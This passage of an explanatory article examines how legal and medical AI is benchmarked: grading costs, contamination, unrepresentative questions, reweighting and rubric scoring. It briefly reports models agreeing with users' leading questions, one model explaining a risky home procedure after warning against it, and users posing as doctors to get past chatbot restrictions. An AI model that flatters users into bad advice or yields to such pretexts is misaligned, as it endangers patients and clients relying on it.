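| 5 minutes | *JudgmentBench* | 750 | $150,000 |
| 10 minutes | assumed | 1,500 | $300,000 |
| 50 minutes | Arnal and colleagues | 7,500 | $1,500,000 |

A rougher measurement is much cheaper. Three lawyers could grade 200 answers in a combined 100 hours, for $20,000, and 200 answers are enough to distinguish an error rate of 17% from one of 5%. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) budgets 125 to 250 expert hours for a first benchmark of 250 legal prompts, which would cost $25,000 to $50,000 at the same hourly wage. Arnal and colleagues resampled their results and found that about 100 questions would have been enough to rank their six models reliably.

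Cost alone does not explain why there were so few expert-graded tests, because a modest grant would pay for a test that shows a model failing often. Showing that a model fails rarely costs far more, and patients and clients most need this evidence before they rely on the model.

### Private records and contested answers

Hospitals and law firms hold large numbers of real questions with professional answers, but they can't share them. Attorney-client privilege protects what clients tell their lawyers, and privacy rules generally keep identifiable health records inside the institution. Even companies that sell legal AI may be unable to see how their customers use it.

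Researchers have found ways around this, but they make the benchmarks somewhat less realistic. Guha and colleagues describe CaseHOLD, a benchmark that reuses the short summaries judges write when they cite earlier cases. A model has to pick the summary that fits a passage from an opinion. This saves experts a lot of work, but disputes with an obvious answer are less likely to produce a judicial opinion, so the questions don't represent the problems people bring to lawyers. Another project, LegalBench, collected more than 160 small tasks by asking lawyers and law professors to contribute their own. This spread the work among many people, but because the tasks are small, the results provide little information about performance on any one of them.

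Experts also disagree about the answers. Two competent lawyers can differ over whether a claim will succeed, which leaves no agreed answer to compare a model's with. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts assessed each excerpt of technical documentation for compliance with the EU's AI Act. *AIReg-Bench* describes their agreement as moderate and too low for strong conclusions, and attributes this to the subjectivity of legal judgment. Graders also disagreed about the business advice in *EuroExec*, where the Kendall's tau between their rankings of the answers was only 0.34 to 0.43.

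Benchmark designers sometimes drop the questions on which experts disagree. The remaining questions have dependable answers, but they are also easier. Guha and colleagues suggest grading how well a model explains the arguments on each side, which is closer to what clients pay lawyers for. But these explanations are open-ended text, so experts have to grade them, which is expensive. Each answer also needs more graders when experts disagree more.

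### Law that changes from county to county

Guha and colleagues argue that law is more sensitive to context than medicine. A chest X-ray that shows pneumonia in Palo Alto also shows it in Tuscaloosa, but the rules for evicting a tenant differ between states and sometimes between counties, and legislatures and courts keep changing them. They conclude that a meaningful test of eviction advice might need a benchmark for each county every year.

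The United States has more than 3,000 counties. If a test asked a model just ten questions about each one, a lawyer who spent ten minutes grading each answer would need 5,000 hours. At $200 an hour, testing a single model once a year would cost $1 million a year.

This large figure applies only to comparing counties. To estimate how often a chatbot misleads tenants across the country, researchers could draw a random sample of counties and look up the local law in each. The result would do little to help a legal aid office in one county, which would have to test the chatbot on its own local rules.

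The contrast with medicine is also smaller than the X-ray example suggests. Treatment guidelines change, so a medical question from 2018 may now have a different right answer. Common diseases and standard treatments vary between countries.

### Publishing the questions or keeping them private

Companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the web. If a benchmark's questions and answers are online, they may end up in the training data, and the model can then score well by remembering them. This problem is called contamination.

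Keeping a benchmark's questions private prevents models from being trained on them, but outsiders then can't check whether the questions are fair or the answers correct. When a benchmark is public, its many users tend to find its errors, and researchers without money can reuse what others have paid for. Academic publishing also encourages openness. The benchmark track at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, generally requires authors to make their data available. Guha and colleagues say that public benchmarks seem to have "expiration dates" because models may later be trained on them. This makes an expensive dataset an even worse investment.

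It is hard to establish how much contamination inflates scores because companies don't disclose their training data. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for it indirectly by giving each model only the answer choices from public medical exam questions and asking it to reconstruct the missing question. The two best models produced a matching question about a quarter of the time, and the weakest did so 9% of the time. When given the full question, models scored an average of 7.4 percentage points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on those they couldn't.

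Even if memory accounted for that whole advantage, it would add only about two points to the overall score of a model that can reconstruct a quarter of the questions. The true effect would be smaller if the model inferred some questions from distinctive answer choices without having seen them. But a model may also have seen questions that it can't reconstruct, so the method can't set a firm upper limit on contamination.

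The question format made a much bigger difference. When the researchers removed the answer choices and asked for a written answer, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some exam questions probably make little sense without their options, but the drop is large enough to suggest that high scores on these public exams are due more to the multiple-choice format than to memorized questions.

One alternative is to keep replacing the questions. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClin*, built 6,605 questions from 1,407 recent case reports with the help of 239 physicians, and they plan to update the set twice a year. New cases help with both contamination and outdated medicine, but each update adds to the expense.

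### Results that arrive after the model has gone

Expert grading is slow and academic publishing is slower, while AI companies replace their models every few months. Even a careful study may describe a product that is no longer available by the time the study is published. The test of Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool had this problem.

Guha and colleagues' article shows how quickly statements in this field become outdated. It states that no public benchmark exists for answering legal research questions. However, *PNAS* received the article in May 2025 and published it in July 2026, nine months after Vals AI had published its comparison of legal research tools.

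Repeating a test would help, but expert-graded tests, unlike exams, are expensive to repeat. In the $300,000 example, testing four models twice a year would cost $2.4 million.

### Who could run the tests

Thomson Reuters had the money and expertise to get lawyers to grade hundreds of answers from its own product, but it kept the questions private. Guha and colleagues argue that the organizations best able to test legal AI have reasons not to publish fair results, while those with better motives lack the resources.

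Vendors have technical staff and money, but they also have products to sell. A company can choose tasks that suit its software, report an average that hides a weak area, or publish only its best run. When Google launched Gemini, it reported a higher score than GPT-4's on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, but it had used an unusual prompting method. GPT-4 scored higher under standard conditions. No law requires makers of legal AI to publish their test results, since most of the rules apply to the lawyers who use the tools. Outside tests are usually voluntary too, so several vendors could withdraw from the Vals AI study.

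Law firms know what questions lawyers ask, and they want to know which tools work. But a firm that has paid to test them gains an advantage over its competitors and has little reason to share the results. Many firms also lack staff who can assess a vendor's technical claims, whereas large hospitals usually have sizeable IT departments.

University researchers are more independent, but they rarely see how practising lawyers use these tools, and many vendors sell only to law firms. In the United States, full access to court decisions usually requires a subscription to one of a few private databases. A researcher who creates the first benchmark for a task can publish it in a good venue, but rerunning it on next year's models does little for their career, even though buyers would find the new results more useful.

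Courts, bar associations and government agencies have a duty to the public and could demand tests that cover the whole market, but few have the technical staff or budget to run them. A federal agency might also struggle to write good questions about the laws of fifty states.

This argument is about incentives, and the article has no data on how often each obstacle has stopped a benchmark. The behaviour of Thomson Reuters and Paxton AI fits the argument well. Medicine provides a partial counterexample, because OpenAI developed HealthBench, a large public test of health conversations, despite its obvious interest in the results. Vendors can therefore publish substantial benchmarks despite a conflict of interest, but the conflict is a good reason for outsiders to examine the questions and scoring.

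Another proposed explanation is professional culture. Medicine has a long tradition of measuring whether treatments work, while lawyers more often measure effort, such as hours spent, and have few agreed ways to judge whether a contract or a brief is good. If this is right, money alone won't fix the shortage, because people would first have to agree on what counts as good legal work.

### Three proposals and their weaknesses

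The most ambitious remedy Guha and colleagues propose is a permanent, independent testing programme. They base the idea on the face recognition test run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that has evaluated such systems since 1994. Companies submit their software, and NIST tests it on private images, so they can't tune it to the answers. Buyers can see how each product performs on different groups of people.

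A legal version would need secure funding and staff with both legal and technical skills, and recent government cuts have made NIST a less likely host. One suggestion is that a large foundation could host it instead. Legal advice would also be harder to grade than face recognition. A computer can mark millions of face recognition attempts because each one either names the right person or doesn't. Legal advice would need expert graders or a trustworthy substitute, and the correct answers would keep changing.

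A consortium is a cheaper option. In MLPerf, which began in 2018, universities and technology companies agreed on standard tests of AI hardware. In a legal consortium, public bodies could choose the tasks, academics could design the tests, and law firms could supply money and graders. Bar associations might let lawyers count grading towards their required training, which would reduce the largest expense.

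But firms would expect something in return. They would probably favour tests of the work they do, such as large commercial contracts, over tests of advice for tenants. They might also insist on seeing the results first, so that competitors couldn't benefit without contributing. The biggest firms would have less reason to keep taking part as they hired their own AI specialists.

The third proposal is to give small grants for narrow projects, such as testing whether a model can tell if a lease provision is enforceable. Priority would go to tools for people who can't afford a lawyer, on topics such as housing, bankruptcy and child custody. This is sensible because these users are the least able to spot a mistake, and no law firm will do the testing for them. But a small grant pays for one small test and leaves no money to repeat it when the model changes.

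Small grants are still the easiest place to start because they need no new institution, but they can't continuously cover a market with dozens of products. That would take something closer to NIST's programme.

### What the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 have changed

Experts have written far more test material in the past two years than Guha and colleagues could draw on in 2024. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench. PRBench and ProfBench contain expert-written criteria for professional work, including law and finance. For *LexRubric* (2026), lawyers and legal scholars prepared 872 tasks at a cost of about $154,000. Three experts worked on each task in turn.

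That is about $177 per task, which is expensive for one question but far less than the $2 million estimate for CUAD. The criteria can also be reused. Once an expert has written down that a good answer must mention a filing deadline, others can check whether any model's answer mentions it without working out the law again.

Someone still has to grade the model's answers. If a physician spent ten minutes on each of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, grading one model would take about 833 hours and cost about $167,000 at $200 an hour. Developers therefore often use another language model as the grader, which makes frequent testing affordable but is useful only if that model grades reliably.

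Arnal and colleagues paid for human grading throughout. Their 47 experts wrote 413 questions, 74 of them about finance, and spent more than 4,000 hours grading answers from six models. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the tasks by the study's definition. The experts rewrote each question, its checklist or both until a weaker model failed to meet more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. The scores therefore measure performance on hard questions rather than everyday ones, as with AA-Omniscience.

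The shortage of difficult, expert-written questions has eased considerably, in law as well as medicine. Tests on real records remain uncommon, and a high score on a benchmark of general legal skill is weak evidence that a model knows this year's eviction rules in a particular county. A model's score also doesn't establish how well a commercial product built on it will work. Arnal and colleagues tested the models alone, with no tools or documents, whereas a law firm buys a model connected to a legal database, and the vendor can change either one after the firm signs the contract.

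## Where can questions that reflect real use come from?

Experts have written many hard questions since 2025, but a test for lawyers or executives may have little in common with what ordinary users ask a chatbot. To measure how often a chatbot misleads its users, researchers need a sample of their questions, and the companies with the best samples mostly keep them private.

### Defining the target population

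Before drawing a sample, researchers have to define which questions belong to the target population. "Medical questions to chatbots" is too vague, because it could cover a nurse checking a dose, a student revising for an exam and a parent with a feverish baby. A usable definition specifies the product, the users, the period and the unit to be sampled. One example is every health conversation that adults in Brazil had with ChatGPT in 2025.

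The same safety ratings can look far more alarming when counted per user instead of per conversation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 health conversations. They had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate how safe the replies were. It rated roughly one in five conversations as high-risk, but 52% to 62% of users, depending on the country, had at least one such conversation.

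The type of question mattered too:

| Type of question | Conversations rated high-risk (range across the four countries) |
|---|---|
| General health information | 7.9% to 11.9% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 22.7% to 34.3% |
| Symptoms and health concerns | 33.4% to 40.3% |
| Managing a condition | 39.8% to 47.7% |

A test of only questions about managing a condition would produce a rate at least three times as high as a test of general questions. No clinician checked the ratings, so the percentages are uncertain. One researcher read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific problem in each, but that check can't reveal dangerous replies that Gemini rated as safe.

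The target population also changes over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* calls this natural prompt distribution shift, meaning a measurable difference between the prompts used to train a model and those it receives after release. This shift makes trends hard to interpret. In the donated histories, the share of high-risk conversations rose with each major model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The newer models may have given worse advice, or people may have started to trust ChatGPT with more serious problems. The rise remained after the researchers adjusted for country and type of question, but that adjustment doesn't account for people asking more serious questions of the same type.

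### Search queries, public chats and forums

Search engines are an obvious source of the public's questions. HealthSearchQA contains 3,173 health queries of the kind people type into a search box. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, describe such queries as short and atomic, meaning that each asks a single self-contained question. These queries are useful for finding out which topics worry people, but less so for testing a chatbot, because its users can describe their situation at length and respond to the answer.

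Public chat logs such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M come closer to real use. Each contains about a million conversations between language models and people who used free public websites. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) searched both for conversations about health. It first removed conversations that were toxic or not in English, then used a language model to filter out fiction, homework and anything unrelated to health, which left about 37,000 conversations. Stricter filtering, removal of duplicates and some manual checks reduced these to HealthChat-11K, a set of 11,000 conversations with 25,000 user messages.

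The conversations are real, but the people in them may not be typical. Paruchuri and colleagues point out that users who know their chats will be published probably hold back. Well-informed patients are also hard to distinguish from students or researchers, and some users pretend to be doctors to get around a chatbot's restrictions. Many of the conversations are several years old, so the replies are weak evidence about current models, although researchers can put the same questions to a new model.

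Forums offer longer accounts and sometimes a professional's answer. MedRedQA uses posts from a public forum where physicians reply, and many include a detailed medical history. In law, the Learned Hands project used posts from Reddit's r/legaladvice, where people ask about evictions, dismissals and divorces. Forum users may wait hours for a reply, so forums probably miss many urgent problems.

Benchmark designers also filter the real questions they collect. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases each week from four online medical communities and had gathered 2,756 at the time of writing. It discards posts that depend on an image or have no reply from a verified physician. Language models then check the remaining cases, and a case is kept only if the patient's account contains more than half of the details needed to answer the question and no medical evidence contradicts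 the physician's advice. These filters make sense for a test that needs dependable answers, but they remove patients who leave out most of their story, and a chatbot has to deal with those patients too.

Some evidence suggests that forum questions can stand in for chatbot questions. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared climate questions from four Reddit forums with those people had put to language models. The two sets were very similar in topic, intent and expected type of answer. It is unclear whether this also holds for questions about illness or legal trouble, since people may tell a chatbot things they would never post in public.

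### Logs that only developers can see

Developers have the best source of such questions because they hold users' conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic. According to the HBS AI Institute, the sample had about 1.1 million conversations, and software did the sorting, so no one on the research team saw users' messages. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that a separate secure system released results only for groups of at least 100 users. Anthropic's Clio similarly uses a language model to summarize conversations and group the summaries, so that analysts see general patterns instead of individual chats.

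The most detailed study of health questions is Microsoft's *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026). It covers more than 500,000 conversations with Copilot, the company's chatbot, from January 2026. Software removed names, addresses and account numbers, and a language model wrote a short summary of each conversation without repeating the user's words. The researchers analysed only the summaries.

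Users asked for general health information in more than 40% of the conversations, and nearly one in five conversations concerned the symptoms, test results or condition of the user or someone close to them. One in seven of these personal questions was about someone other than the user, such as a child or a parent. Questions about symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night. Phone users asked more about their own health, while desktop users more often wanted help with research or paperwork, so a sample from one type of device would be misleading.

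These studies show a realistic mix of questions, but they don't include an error rate. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages are about health care. TechTarget's *Patients send 2M messages to ChatGPT. How can docs respond?* notes that OpenAI's report does not discuss whether the answers were accurate. The privacy measures are part of the reason, because a physician can't judge a reply from a one-line summary of the conversation. Human review is still possible when conversations are available for people to read, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues had clinicians label a sample of such conversations to check their software.

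### Professional records, experts and invented patients

Questions can come from professional records, which describe real cases in detail. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, which gives a model 100 tasks across 21 medical specialties in a closed copy of a health record system. NOHARM, a benchmark of harmful medical advice, uses real consultations between doctors. But a record contains what a professional thought worth writing down about someone who had already reached a clinic. Records rarely show how patients first described the problem, and they rarely include people who asked a chatbot and stayed at home.

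Experts can write questions about any situation they consider important, including ones too rare to appear in a sample of chats. But because they know which facts matter, they tend to include them. A lawyer writing a question about an eviction will probably mention the date of the notice, which a worried tenant may leave out. Draelos and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing medical advice on questions that patients ask, but researchers who test chatbots on elections usually write their own questions.

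Synthetic questions, which a language model or a template produces, cost the least to produce and raise few privacy concerns. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the benchmark's 5,000 conversations came from synthetic generation and from people trying to make models fail. The danger is that synthetic patients resemble each other more than real ones do. Rajkomar and colleagues found that a set of 3,271 prompts about sleep and fitness data came from only 857 invented cases, each turned into three or five prompts. The set is therefore much less varied than its size suggests.

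### How real conversations differ from exam questions

An exam question usually supplies the relevant facts, asks one thing and includes the right answer among the options. A vignette, a short written case description, has no answer options but is still carefully edited. The messages in HealthChat-11K average 24 tokens, or somewhat under 20 words. In one, the user lists dizziness, a runny nose, being unable to breathe, boredom and a lack of appetite, then asks what is wrong. An exam writer would have included an age and a timeline, and would not have listed boredom alongside trouble breathing.

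Many real conversations also continue after the first answer. In HealthChat-11K, 45% of conversations had at least two user messages and 18% had four or more. By contrast, 92% of the questions in the six health benchmarks that Rajkomar and colleagues examined had only a single message.

Later messages can change the right answer. One person asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites experiments in which people had trouble supplying the necessary details, and others in which models did much worse when they received the facts over several messages instead of all at once.

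How researchers handle the earlier messages in a conversation can affect a score considerably. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system from the company TietAI and its results on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 test based on clinicians' conversations. Giving the system only the user's last message lowered its score by about 6 points, although only 22% of the cases have more than one turn. If the single-turn cases were unaffected, scores on the others fell by about 27 points on average.

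Leading questions are also common. They ask, for example, whether a particular drug will work rather than which drug is best for a condition. Models tend to agree with their users, so a leading question may draw out bad advice that a neutral one would not. Paruchuri and colleagues found leading questions in about 23% of messages that asked for a treatment recommendation, and in a third of the conversations containing such a request. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of the leading questions. One judged 26 of the suggested treatments inappropriate and the other 28, but they agreed on only 18 of these (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.48). The share of inappropriate suggestions could reasonably be put between 24% and 48%, depending on whether both clinicians or only one had to judge a treatment inappropriate.

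One parent wanted to perform a medical procedure on a child at home. The model correctly replied that only professionals should do it, but then explained how to do it.

The missing facts may also be in an earlier conversation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had Gemini rate 5,657 conversations a second time, with a profile of what the user had previously revealed about their health. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country. About a quarter of the conversations first rated safe were now rated high-risk. The increase was largest for fitness advice, since heavy lifting is fine for most people but risky after some operations. Part of the rise could come from the method, because a model that has read a list of someone's illnesses may rate everything as riskier. But Gemini also raised the safety scores of 12% to 14% of the conversations, so it didn't simply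 lower every score.

### How far benchmarks are from real questions

Rajkomar and colleagues, who work at Apple, measured the mismatch in health by classifying 18,707 questions from six public benchmarks. They compared the results with a national survey of visits to doctors' offices in the United States:

| Reason | Benchmark questions | Visits to doctors' offices |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic condition | 5.5% | 39% |
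| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of the questions, and text copied from a medical record in only 0.6%. Children and people over 65 together accounted for 11%.

These gaps are large, but visits to a doctor are an imperfect standard, because people may go to a doctor for a repeat prescription and ask a chatbot what the drug does. The age comparison is weaker still, because the researchers could identify an older person only if the question hinted at their age, which real users often don't mention. Chat logs would be a fairer comparison, and they support at least one of the criticisms. In the Copilot study, 12.8% of the symptom questions were requests to explain laboratory or imaging results.

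Liu and colleagues compared ClimaQA, a climate benchmark generated from textbooks, with real users' prompts. About 60% of the benchmark's questions are requests to look up a fact, a share roughly 40 percentage points higher than among users' questions. Users more often want advice or help with writing, and they ask about policy and energy, which the benchmark barely covers. The differences in the kind of help requested remained when the researchers looked only at questions about atmospheric science, the benchmark's main topic.

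The mismatch extends beyond health and climate. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) used surveys and usage logs to identify six common uses of language models, including summarizing text and reviewing someone's work, and picked out suitable benchmarks for only four. None of these studies shows that models do worse on questions benchmarks leave out, and Rajkomar and colleagues complain that nobody has evidence either way.

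### Questions chosen because models fail them

Even a benchmark made from real prompts can be unrepresentative if its designers keep only the hard ones. *Prosa* (2026), which introduces a test based on Brazilian users' chats, reports that Arena-Hard-Auto's designers picked 500 challenging prompts from the logs of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. OpenAI likewise selected HealthBench's conversations for difficulty and wanted current models to have substantial room for improvement. If every model scores 98% on a test, developers can't tell which one is better, and they waste expensive grading time on answers that are almost all fine.

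The effect on scores is large. OpenAI published results for the same models on HealthBench and on HealthBench Hard, a more challenging selection. The scores are shares of the available rubric points, so they can't be turned directly into error rates:

| Model (2025 or earlier) | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2% | 46.2% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% |

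For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI started with 15,079 conversations and kept 525 (about 3.5%), deliberately favouring examples that were hard for current models. *MDIA* lists 269 of the 525 as difficult and 191 as red-teaming, meaning attempts to provoke a bad answer. Physicians' own written answers scored 43.7%, which doesn't mean that physicians give bad answers more than half the time. The test is good for tracking progress on hard cases, but it doesn't measure how often clinicians get bad answers in ordinary use.

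Selecting for difficulty can also distort rankings. Suppose two equally good models fail on different questions, and researchers keep only the questions that the first one failed. The first model will then score near zero, while the second will score much higher.

### From a hard test to an everyday error rate

If researchers know how common each type of question is, they can correct for an unrepresentative test by reweighting the results. Suppose half of a test consists of rare, hard questions, on which a model makes errors 30% of the time, and half consists of routine questions, on which it makes errors 4% of the time. Its error rate on the test is

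0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 4% = 17%

If only 5% of real questions are hard, the error rate in use is

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 4% = 5.3%

The model and its answers are the same, but the error rate is less than a third as high. Most of the errors, 3.8 points out of 5.3, come from routine questions, so a developer who worked only on hard questions would leave most of the errors unfixed.

This doesn't mean that tests should copy the real mix of questions. Rare questions may be the ones where a mistake kills someone, and a random sample would contain too few of them. Here are two ways to choose 200 questions in the same example, with approximate 95% margins of error:

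| How the 200 questions are chosen | Hard questions | Margin for the hard questions | Margin for the everyday rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | ±28 points | ±3.1 points |
| Half hard, then reweighted | 100 | ±9 points | ±3.7 points |

Including many more hard questions makes the everyday error rate slightly less precise but the error rate for hard questions far more precise, which is usually worthwhile in medicine. Guha and colleagues give the example of software that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 overall but only 0.77 for patients who had not yet been treated, who most needed the diagnosis.

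Public benchmarks still contain very few questions about the most dangerous situations. Rajkomar and colleagues found that 73 of the 18,707 questions involved suicidal thoughts, and only nine of these were in the newer benchmarks, which cover conversations and wearable data. Nine questions are too few to show that a model handles such conversations safely.

Reweighting is simple, but outsiders usually don't know the weights. The usage studies help only a little, because they sort conversations by purpose and not by difficulty or danger. Weights from one country could also be quite wrong for another, since general health information accounted for 49% of the donated health conversations in Nigeria but only 28% in Brazil.

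Correct weights are not enough if the test questions differ from real ones of the same type. If every emergency in a test comes with a clear description and real emergencies don't, reweighting will produce a precise error rate for clearly described emergencies rather than for real ones.

### Privacy against realism

The details that make a health question realistic could often also identify the person who asked it. A patient's age, job, town and unusual combination of drugs may all affect the right advice. Removing them protects the patient but makes the question more like a vignette. Published conversations can also end up in models' training data, which would contaminate the benchmark.

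The case for giving outside researchers access to chat logs is that they can't otherwise check how often these products cause harm. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that manufacturers have to monitor medicines after approval. There is no comparable system for medical advice from language models. Vetted researchers could work inside a developer's secure system, as they already do with some sensitive government data, and publish only totals. But users did not share their symptoms with a chatbot so that strangers could study them, and a developer that opened its logs would take a legal and commercial risk with little to gain.

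Researchers can collect donated conversations without a company's permission. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants used ChatGPT's export feature, and a program on their computers removed names and email addresses before the upload. The method is promising, but the donors were paid crowdworkers, and those in India and Pakistan were mostly young and male. People with the most sensitive problems may be the least willing to take part, or may delete some chats before donating. A few heavy users can also dominate the results, as when 107 Brazilians supplied almost half of the conversations that Gemini rated with a health profile.

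Consent is another problem. Someone who donates a conversation about a partner's depression or a child's illness can't really consent on that person's behalf, and the Copilot study suggests that such conversations are common. Removing names only partly solves this, because a detailed story can still identify someone.

A less intrusive option is for developers to grade a random sample of their own logs automatically and publish error rates for each type of question. Software already sorts conversations by topic without showing them to anyone. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's grading. Independent experts could reduce that problem by writing the grading criteria and checking them on conversations whose users had agreed to human review.

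Developers could also publish only the share of conversations that falls into each category. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted their donated conversations into the 12 categories Microsoft had used for Copilot, so researchers can already compare how common each category is in the two datasets. If developers regularly released such shares, with separate figures for emergencies and other dangerous situations, outsiders could use them to weight expert-graded answers to public questions. This would give a rough error rate without anyone having to read private conversations.

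## How do experts turn an open-ended answer into a score?

Experts usually score an open-ended answer in one of four ways. They give it a label, rate it on several scales, check it against a rubric written for that question, or compare it with another answer without knowing who wrote either one. The choice of method matters because the same answer can do well under one and badly under another.

### Labels from a written coding scheme

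A coding scheme is a list of categories with written definitions. A grader reads each answer and picks the category that fits, and the error rate is the share of answers in the categories that count as errors. Researchers used this method to test Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of how well models do professional work, used a simpler scheme. Other experts looked at pieces of work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human professional's and rated how bad they were. Work was "catastrophic" if it was harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis; "bad" if it was unfit for use but not dangerous; and "acceptable but subpar" if it was usable but weaker than the professional's.

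About 29% of the experts' ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so at most 61% of its work lost. If the rated pieces were typical of the work that lost, at most 18% of all its work was unfit for use and at most 2% was catastrophic.

Labeling takes the least work, because a grader makes one decision per answer and nobody has to prepare anything for each question. Labels also give an error rate directly. But a label doesn't record what was wrong, and the error rate depends heavily on where the designers set the cutoff. Counting only catastrophic answers gives an error rate about a tenth as high as counting every answer unfit for use.

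### Ratings on several scales

Graders can also rate each answer on several qualities. The best-known early example is Google's study of its medical model Med-PaLM, which Singhal, Azizi and colleagues published in 2023 as *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*. A panel of clinicians judged answers to 140 health questions, some from Med-PaLM and some from other clinicians. Their form included these three items:

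| Problem with the answer | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Not in line with scientific consensus | 7.4% | 7.1% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate content | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Could lead to harm | 5.9% | 5.7% |

Med-PaLM's error rate could therefore be 6%, 7% or 19%, depending on which rating item is used to count errors. Google described the model as on par with clinicians. That description is fair for consensus and harm, but not for incorrect content.

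Ratings on a 1-to-5 scale can also obscure large differences. In the *EuroExec* study, Arnal and colleagues had experts rate answers on five qualities, such as reasoning and communication, and also mark them against a checklist. Answers by human experts averaged 4.33 and those from Fable 5 averaged 4.14, but the human answers met 94.9% of the checklist's requirements and Fable 5's met 61.9%. The checklist comparison favors the humans, because they wrote the checklist and answered only 33 of the 413 questions. Even so, the ratings barely reflect how much the model left out.

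Averaging makes this worse, because an answer that gets a 1 for reasoning and a 5 for everything else still averages 4.2, above Fable 5's mean. The five ratings also tended to rise and fall together, so they provide less information than five independent ratings would.

Scales need no preparation for each question, but graders use them differently. The correlation between two experts' ratings of the same answer was only 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the checklist, it was 0.52.

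### Rubrics written for each question

A rubric breaks the judgment of an answer into many small ones. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the company Scale AI with 600 finance questions and 500 legal ones. The 182 professionals who wrote the questions based them on their own work or on what clients ask them. Those who wrote legal questions had a law degree, and those who wrote finance questions had a master's degree, a CFA (a qualification for investment professionals) or at least six years' experience.

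The expert who writes each question also writes 10 to 30 criteria that a grader can mark as met or not met. Each criterion has to contain everything the grader needs. For a question about how a bank can keep enough liquid assets after a shock to the bond market, the first criterion gives the formula for the liquidity ratio that a good answer should state. A second expert then reviews and edits the criteria.

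The author chooses a level of importance for each criterion and then a number of points within that level:

| Level | Points |
|---|---|
| Essential to an adequate answer | 8 to 10 |
| Important, but not strictly required | 4 to 7 |
| Useful detail | 1 to 3 |
| Minor flaw or irrelevant tangent | −1 to −3 |
| Significant error | −4 to −7 |
| Harmful, or makes the whole answer invalid | −8 to −10 |

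Negative criteria describe things a good answer should not contain, so an answer that "meets" one loses points. An author might deduct points for discussing a section of the tax code that has nothing to do with the question. The score for an answer is:

score = points for all criteria met, positive and negative / total of the positive points

The benchmark score is the average over all questions, or zero if that average is negative.

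Suppose a 45-year-old American asks how to move savings from a former employer's retirement plan into an individual account. Here is an invented rubric, with two answers:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a direct transfer between the accounts | +10 | met | met |
| Explains that the plan will withhold 20% for tax if it pays the worker instead | +8 | met | met |
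| Warns of tax and a penalty if the worker deposits the money too late | +7 | – | met |
| Compares the fees of the two accounts | +6 | met | – |
| Asks about any unpaid loan from the old plan | +5 | – | met |
| Lists the paperwork | +4 | – | met |
| Gives a deadline longer than the legal 60 days | −10 | – | met |
| **Total, out of 40** | | **24 (60%)** | **24 (60%)** |

Everything in Answer A is true, and it lost 40% of the points only for leaving things out. Answer B also scored 60%, but it gives a false deadline that could cost the worker thousands of dollars. Like Vals AI's accuracy scores, the 60% average does not show that one of the answers contains a serious error.

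Negative points penalize only the mistakes that the rubric's author anticipated. Without the last criterion, which penalizes the wrong deadline, Answer B's score would rise to 34 out of 40, or 85%. When a rubric does include such mistakes, benchmark designers could also report how many answers contain one worth −8 or lower, or fail those answers regardless of their total.

The percentage also depends on the formula. To compare categories of criteria, Akyürek and colleagues use a second formula, which measures from the lowest possible total instead of from zero. In the invented example, totals can range from −10 to 40, so both answers are 34 points above the minimum out of a possible 50, or 68%. A blank page would total 0, which is 10 points above the minimum, and get 20%.

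*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler system with no negative points. The benchmark, from the chip company NVIDIA, has 80 tasks in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry, each calling for a report of several pages. Criteria are worth from 1 point (additional) to 4 (critical), and the score is the share of points earned. A false statement lowers the score only if it makes the report fail a criterion. Failing one critical criterion lowers the score as much as failing four 1-point criteria.

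### What rubrics cost and miss

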